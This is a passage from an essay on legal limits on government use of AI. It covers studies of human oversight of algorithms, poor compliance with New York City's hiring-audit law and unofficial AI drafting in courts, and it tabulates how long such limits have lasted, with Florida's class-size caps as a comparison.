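People can also ignore a system almost entirely. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the change in release rates was small and faded as judges returned to their old habits. Judges have secure jobs and high status, and nobody could easily punish them for disagreeing with the score, whereas a caseworker with a daily target is in a much weaker position to disagree.

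In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. He would require agencies to show in advance that a system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. This would be demanding, but agencies could do part of the testing at little expense. Airport security systems sometimes insert an image of a weapon into a bag's X-ray to check whether the screener notices. Similarly, a benefits office could put drafts with known mistakes into a referee's queue and publish how many the referee catches.

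The order in which people judge a case and see the AI's advice may matter too. In experiments by Ujué Agudo and colleagues (*The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, 2024), people judged simulated cases with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. They were more accurate if they made their own judgment before seeing the advice. A law could require officials to do the same, but the AI would then save them much less time.

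### Rules that people don't follow

A limit can also fail because nobody checks whether people obey it. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that screen job applicants with certain software to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, but outsiders could not tell because the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors had found at least 17 among the same companies.

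Unofficial use is even harder to police, because officials may not see it as delegation. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases noticed serious errors, and both later told a senator that their staff had used AI in drafting the rulings. In one case an intern had used ChatGPT against the judge's own policy. A draft with no obvious mistakes would probably have passed without anyone knowing that AI had written it. In a 2024 British survey by Charlotte Blease and colleagues, one in five general practitioners had used generative AI in their work, when they had little official guidance on it.

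A ban on all such use would be almost impossible to enforce. Requiring officials to record their use of AI is more realistic, but people who fear punishment will not report it. Governments may do better to supply an approved tool that logs its use automatically. That would make the use visible but also encourage more of it.

### Which limits have been tested

| Limit | Began | Tests so far | State in December 2026 |
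|---|---|---|---|
| French rule against basing court decisions on personality profiles | 1978 | Many changes of government and several budget crises | In force |
| French rule against administrative decisions by computer alone | 1978 | Many changes of government and several budget crises | Loosened in 2018, but a person must decide appeals |
| EU right to a human decision | 1995 | The euro debt crisis and many changes of government | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
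| British version of that right | 1998 | Departure from the EU and a change of government in 2024 | Loosened |
| German rule on automated administrative decisions | 2017 | Two changes of chancellor | In force |
| French ban on profiling judges | 2019 | Budget disputes that brought down governments in 2024 and 2025 | In force |
| New York's law on state agencies | 2024 | Too young to judge | In force, but much reduced |
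| Illinois's ban on AI therapy | 2025 | Too young to judge | In force |
| EU high-risk rules for benefits, education, policing and courts | Due in 2026 | Not yet applied | Postponed to December 2027 |

The older limits have mostly lasted, but for most of that time computers could not do the work. In 1990, requiring a judge to make the decision cost France almost nothing, because no machine could replace the judge. The ban on profiling judges still costs almost nothing, so its survival through two budget disputes is weak evidence that a rule requiring thousands of salaries would last.

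Limits on nuclear power and port automation have lasted even though they were expensive, but neither requires a government to pay public employees. Florida's limit on class sizes is a closer comparison. In 2002 its voters amended the state constitution to allow no more than 18 pupils in a class for the youngest children, 22 in the middle grades and 25 in high school. The extra teachers cost the state billions of dollars. In 2010, after the financial crisis, legislators asked voters to relax the caps. About 55 percent agreed, but the amendment needed 60 percent, so the caps stayed.

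The next year, the legislature cut the number of courses that counted as "core", to which the caps applied, from 849 to 304. Many classes could then grow without a constitutional amendment. A parliament that promised a human decision in every benefit case could save money in the same way, by defining "decision" to exclude most of the office's work.
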